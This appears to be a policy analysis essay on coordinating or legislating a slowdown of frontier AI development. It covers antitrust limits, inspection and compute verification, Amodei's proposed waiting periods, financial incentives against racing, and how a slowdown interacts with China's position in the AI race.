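According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, Altman sees no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, and says OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) that it expects to make a model much more capable. A company can do this without a rival's permission. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and needed no waiver. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation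 on safety rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Altman is therefore probably right about most safety work, and Amodei is right that a joint limit on speed is legally risky. The antitrust agencies make a similar distinction. In a 2014 statement, they told companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this reasoning covers reports of model flaws and misuse but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate training investment, release dates or the pace of development.

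Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering guidance.

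In December 2024, the outgoing administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated guidance as a future step. Most of the antitrust specialists it consulted opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. Guidance would not stop private parties from suing, because it only describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law.

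Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption for sharing threat information could shorten the monitoring lag a little, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

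Felstead prefers a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold. The companies would then need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Embedded evaluators can read training records, interview staff and check whether a company follows its stated practices. Holland & Knight compare them to the supervisors that American regulators station inside large banks, and note that each company can admit them without coordinating with its rivals.

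Evaluators can verify some forms of slowdown fairly directly. If a developer has promised not to use a new model for research for 90 days, evaluators should be able to tell from its usage logs whether anyone did. They can also see how many people and chips a project has. Measuring the speed of research is harder. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. Even if that were the whole monitoring lag, it would be slightly too long in Fudenberg and Koh's example at a hazard of 0.7, with time measured in years.

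Reports of compute use are less intrusive. A developer or its cloud provider states how many chips ran, for how long, and how large the training run was. These reports work well for checking a training cap, because a very large run needs thousands of chips in a few places. They are much less useful for checking a promise to do less research. In Gan's baseline, developers put 50% of their compute into research. A developer that promised 25% but secretly kept to 50% would use as many chips as an honest one and finish about four months earlier. To detect this, an inspector would have to know what each group of chips was doing.

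Even an agreement that every developer kept might not slow progress enough. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a company could honestly call a project safety research and still advance. Progress could also keep accelerating under a fixed number of chips and researchers, because better methods get more from each chip and AI assistance gets more from each researcher. Inspectors can check the inputs to research much better than its speed, so developers would probably have to write the agreement in terms of inputs and revise the limits often.

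Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one in use. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released differed from the version that was audited. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, so that the company supplying the computing power could check whether the model it runs has the same fingerprint.

None of this shortens the monitoring lag unless rivals learn of a breach. They won't learn of one from an evaluator that reports only to the company's board, but giving them details of each other's progress may expose all the companies to an antitrust claim. An auditor could avoid much of that risk by telling the other developers only whether each company had kept to the limit.

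### Amodei's outline for a law

A law can bind a developer that would never sign an agreement. Amodei's outline of 30 November has five parts, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarise:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
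- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much stronger new model could not help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Risk assessments and evaluators mainly shorten the monitoring lag. The power to block and the waiting period reduce T.

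The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose research is f times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. During a wait of w days, the developer does work that would take w/f days with the new model, so the next generation arrives w × (1 − 1/f) days later. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's 14-day wait and to the two lengths that Amodei suggests for a law.

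| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule would constrain developers little today and much more as AI took over the research. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend the required wait, according to Freedom Bunker. A developer might still evade the rule by building a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, which leaves another gap if a company decides for itself what counts as safety.

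The gain from breaking the rule grows with the delay the rule causes. In the first row, a developer that ignored the 90-day wait would be 21 days ahead. With Gan's contest formula and three equal developers, its chance of winning the prize would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. In June, a draft House bill proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that failed to meet its rules on audits and reporting, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A fine at that rate would total $90 million over the wait, about half of the roughly $184 million that Anthropic alone took in each day in the third quarter. Extra danger aside, the fine would outweigh the gain only if the prize was worth less than about $8 billion.

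The power to block a model is more promising, because it removes the gain from defecting instead of putting a price on it, but speed matters here too. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have had the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The developer could have kept using the model internally until the court ruled. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged the draft weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdown, but added that people who distrusted the president might want those powers to be weak.

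President Trump would probably veto a binding law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to bring it to a vote, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those additions would make a race easier to see but would not slow it.

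### Deposits, shares and pooled profits

Developers could also change their payoffs privately, if antitrust law let them. For example, each could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if caught racing. In the two-developer game, defection gains 1, so a deposit worth slightly more than 1 is enough to deter it if discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the deposit must be worth more than 4. Unlike a fine, a deposit doesn't have to be collected afterwards. The third party could pay a lost deposit to the developers that had held back, which would raise S but also give them a reason to make false accusations.

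Developers could instead own parts of one another. If A and B each hold a fraction s of the other, A gets 6(1 − s) from racing alone, because the rest goes to B's shareholders and A's stake in B earns nothing. If A slows down while B races, A gets 6s instead of 0. When s is above one-sixth, each developer does better by slowing down whatever the other does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game.

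Gan's three-developer game has a similar result. When one developer races and two hold back, the racer gets 2.24 and the others get 0.54 each, compared with 1.59 each under joint restraint. If every developer owned a fraction s of each rival, the racer would get 2.24 − 3.4s, which is less than 1.59 when s is above about 19%. At that threshold, each company's other shareholders would own about 62% of it. The three could also remove the gain from racing by paying about 57% of their profits into a common fund and dividing it equally.

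Actual stakes among AI companies are one-sided. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Google's parent company has a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not own comparable stakes in Google. Such a stake weakens only the owner's incentive to race. Companies can also easily avoid pooling profits while they reinvest everything they earn, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Mutual stakes and profit pooling both resemble a merger, so they would probably worry antitrust authorities more than a pause would. Rivals that share profits also have less reason to compete on price or quality.

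Willison (2026) quotes a simpler idea from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Falling behind would then be less damaging, because a follower could work with the leader's model, and getting ahead would bring a handicap. A follower using the best model could still overtake the leader and push the frontier forward, and the rule would bind it only then, so Howard's claim that the frontier could not advance by definition isn't quite right. Developers would also have to agree on whose model is best, and one could avoid the handicap by hiding its best model. Howard opposes slowing AI down and offered the idea as a test for companies that say they want to.

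Publishing all findings would remove any developer's lead, and in Gan's model it slowed developers to the pace of the common rule even without a speed limit. However, each measure still leaves some reward for defecting.

| Device | What it changes | What a defector would still keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators and compute reports | the monitoring lag | the lead it built before discovery |
| Fine or deposit | T | the lead, minus the payment |
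| Power to block models | T | what it learned before the order |
| Shares in rivals | T and S | its own part of the prize, and control of the technology |
| Pooled profits | T and S | income outside the pool, and control of the technology |
| Leader abstains | T and S | the advantage of a stronger model it has hidden |
| Full publication | T and S | whatever it did not publish |

A large enough lead could outweigh any of these payments, because a company that won the contest could afford to lose its deposit. Financial measures also don't deter a leader who wants control more than money. They work best against small defections. Stopping a serious attempt to win requires fast detection and someone with the power to intervene.

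### Does a legal slowdown protect the incumbents?

Many people share David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture. Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

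Others distrust the inspectors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such ties give rivals a reason to doubt a favourable report, though they do not prove that an evaluator is biased. An agreement depends on rivals believing those reports. Much of this objection would disappear if a regulator assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers.

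Amodei argues that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's outline would also not shield a company from lawsuits merely because it had obeyed the rules, and it would leave states free to pass stricter laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits less well with that position, since it would have overridden more state law than the FRONTIER Act.

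Risk assessments and audits cost a large company relatively little, but could keep a smaller one out of the market if the law applied to it. A waiting period for much stronger models slows the leaders first and gives followers time to catch up. It is the part of Amodei's plan that looks least like regulatory capture, because a rule written mainly to protect incumbents would make entry more expensive without slowing the incumbents themselves. But a follower that caught up would face the same limit and might never overtake the leader, so a slowdown could protect the leaders' profits even if it also made everyone safer.

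Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption, but a legal limit on speed would not need the exemption. Developers that asked only for the limit and let the government choose the inspectors would be harder to accuse of building a cartel. They would also give up their influence over the terms, which would be better evidence of their motives than publishing another essay.

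## Rivals outside the agreement

An American law could bind all five frontier developers, but not the Chinese companies a few months behind them. If those companies keep going while the Americans slow down, the gap closes. A coalition can therefore slow down only as far as its lead allows, unless the outsiders join or slow down too.

### Spending a lead

Suppose a coalition is nine months ahead of its nearest outsider, counted in months of progress at full speed. If the members halve their speed and the outsider continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In general, if the members move at a fraction s of full speed and the outsider at a fraction v, a lead of L months lasts

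L/(v − s) months.

In this example the members take 18 months to make nine months of progress, so they gain a delay of nine months. The table compares this with other speeds.

| Members' speed | Lead lasts (outsider at 100%) | Delay gained | Lead lasts (outsider at 80%) | Delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (a pause) | 9 months | 9 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months | 30 months | 15 months |
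| 70% | 30 months | 9 months | 90 months | 27 months |

If the outsider moves at full speed, the total delay equals the members' lead, however quickly they use it up. If the outsider moves at 80% speed, the members can slow to 80% without losing ground, and only slowing further uses up their lead. In that case the mildest slowdown gains the longest delay, though it takes seven and a half years.

These figures let the outsider draw level. A coalition that insists on staying three months ahead can spend only six of its nine months.

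### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI measured its average gap of seven months by comparing the public release dates of American models with those of equally capable Chinese models. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a judgement rather than a measurement, but they are plausible given METR's finding that Anthropic had kept one model internal for more than three months.

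Another method estimates the lead from compute. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs. That leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's figure, although the evidence on distillation is thin.

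The lead also depends on the task. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data from one measurement platform on which Chinese models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost of American ones, while the American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that "the lead" means little unless one specifies the capability and whether the lead can survive the next release. The capabilities that matter most for a slowdown are those that create the danger. ChinaTalk judges that China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself. Automated AI research and cyberattacks both depend on this skill. The coalition may therefore have a lead of less than nine months in the capabilities where it most needs one.

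### Catching up, copying and reacting

An outsider can close the gap with members through its own work, by learning from them, or by speeding up because they have slowed down. The quality of the evidence differs for each.

On their own, Chinese developers would probably advance more slowly than American ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which matches the rule in Gan's model that quadrupling compute doubles the pace. On these figures, the American company could match its counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute, working at a little over half its full speed.

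That estimate leaves out copying, and Parrack warns that theft or distillation could erase the American lead overnight. The estimate would also be too optimistic if China pooled its compute across companies while American rivals could not, or if chip export controls failed.

Direct evidence of copying exists, but its effect on progress is harder to measure. ChinaTalk describes campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, including one by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. China's Ministry of Commerce calls the American accusations groundless. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning, and says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. But customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code, and resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies.

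Chinese developers also save money by waiting, because training environments and specialised datasets that American companies buy at a premium are often much cheaper a few months later. ChinaTalk compares the advantages of following to cycling close behind a leader, where there is less wind, and estimates that without them China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

If so, the outsiders' speed depends partly on the members' speed. When members slow down, outsiders have fewer new models to learn from, so assuming that outsiders continue at full speed overstates how fast they would catch up. In ChinaTalk's example, if copying is worth about six months to China and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. Members could combine such delays with a slowdown.

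No coalition has tried a long slowdown, so nobody has seen how outsiders would respond. Theory is also inconclusive, since rivals in Gan's model may slow down or speed up when one developer holds back. Roussel and colleagues model a "subversion" case, in which the follower races while the leader pauses. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this case to Amodei's plan. In the model, the follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as harmful enough, and restricting its chips does not change that. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more to get China to slow down voluntarily than widening the lead would.

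A wider lead could even provoke a reaction from China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

### A year or two against many years

According to Bauschard and Kumari, Amodei argues in the September essay that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. But the large reduction in risk that Amodei hopes for depends on gaining an extra year or two.

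Against an outsider at full speed, the present lead would give members nine months, less than the year at the low end of Amodei's range, so the plan needs a longer lead or a slower China. Amodei wants both, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI companies. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his essay's prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If they held China to 80% of full speed, members working at half speed would have 15 months before China caught up, which is within Amodei's range. That would require the controls to work much better against copying than they have so far.

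The AI Futures Project doubts that even two years would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

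The two also disagree about a pause. Amodei opposes one partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

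Under the simple arithmetic, a pause gives the negotiators nine months at most. If talks failed after six, only three months of the lead would remain for the fallback plan.

The disagreement is mainly about how long it takes to learn to control very capable systems, which neither side can show. Gan's model somewhat supports Lifland, because most of the benefit of a common rule in the model depends on waiting more than four years. But the model takes its starting risk from the AI Futures Project itself, so it isn't independent evidence. Someone who assumes a much lower starting risk could reasonably think that waiting a year or two would remove most of the risk that can be removed.

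Amodei's proposals so far would use up little of the lead. Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. If so, the postponement would set Anthropic back much less in the contest than the earlier calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed that Anthropic's systems would arrive six weeks later.

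ChinaTalk and Parrack support part of Amodei's case. Both conclude that the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead, and ChinaTalk adds that it could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Parrack also argues that a country with more chips can use more AI even if its models are no better. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as much as China. These arguments suggest that the United States could take a first domestic step without losing its lead, but they don't show that the step would last long enough to make the risk very small.

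Others reject any slowdown because of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to TheWrap. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This objection is strong against a slowdown that outlasts the lead over China, but much weaker against one that uses up two months of it. Critics who oppose even that slowdown must think either that the danger from AI is small or that losing nearly any ground to China would be worse.

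### What Washington and Beijing replied

President Trump responded with hostility, saying during a trip to Ireland that negative forces were bringing up things that would not happen. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026) quotes his reason for wanting to keep the American lead: "whoever wins AI wins." He also called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In the terms used earlier, these remarks imply a very high value of winning, W, and a low probability of catastrophe, q. A government with those beliefs may be in a deadlock.

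The White House's actions were slightly more accommodating. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit later in September, it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. After the accord with the six companies, Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither the hotline nor the committee would limit the speed of AI development.

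Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo neither offered nor ruled out a Chinese slowdown.

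State media were harsher. An editorial in the tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI development. It also said that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, so it did not dismiss the danger. In the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw both American camps as trying to contain China. Senior officials in Beijing also worry about AI, but the security official Chen Yixin wrote mainly about hostile forces using it against the state. If the Chinese government fears foreign AI more than its own, it has little reason to slow its own companies.

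Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator, found it contradictory that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. The two aims can be compatible, because a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to end it. But Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking cooperation. In Nordhaus's climate club, tariffs led countries to join because members were exempt from them. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does can slow its progress, but they don't give it a reason to sign an agreement.

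### A small coalition first or a treaty first

In his September essay, Amodei describes several levels of agreement with China. The narrowest would ban certain dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Further steps include testing models for acute risks, a global standards body and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A broad limit on AI progress would be the hardest to agree on, because the reward for defecting could be enormous. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement only with strong verification, or with terms so limited that a breach would not bring a decisive military advantage. Such limited terms keep the temptation payoff low, but they also mean the easiest agreements to reach slow development least.

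Modest terms are also easier to verify. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei models his speed limit on SALT, the American-Soviet agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training the next AI model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so a treaty on speed would need inspectors inside.

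A domestic coalition could start sooner than an international treaty. In June Anthropic noted that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and if developers kept racing while governments negotiated, a treaty might come too late. But a coalition that slows down first makes staying out more attractive. If two countries faced the payoffs of the first two-developer game and the United States slowed down regardless, China would get 6 by racing and 5 by joining. Every month of delay would also bring China closer to the lead.

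Starting with a treaty that has a minimum-participation clause avoids this problem, because China would then choose between a payoff of 5 for joining and 1 for a joint race. However, one refusal would leave everyone racing.

The United States could combine the two by slowing down for a fixed period and continuing only if China had joined by the end of it. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, six months at half speed would shorten the American lead by three months, and a six-month pause would shorten it by six. The pause is a stronger signal, but it also doubles what China gains by stalling. In either case China has to believe the deadline, and an American government that had just passed a popular safety law might find it hard to let the law lapse. Congress could make the condition more believable by passing a mild limit that applies regardless and a stricter one that takes effect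 only once China has adopted a comparable limit. Heitzig and colleagues suggest the same kind of conditional law for carbon emissions. China would then gain little by waiting, because the part of the slowdown that reduces the American lead most would not begin until China joined.
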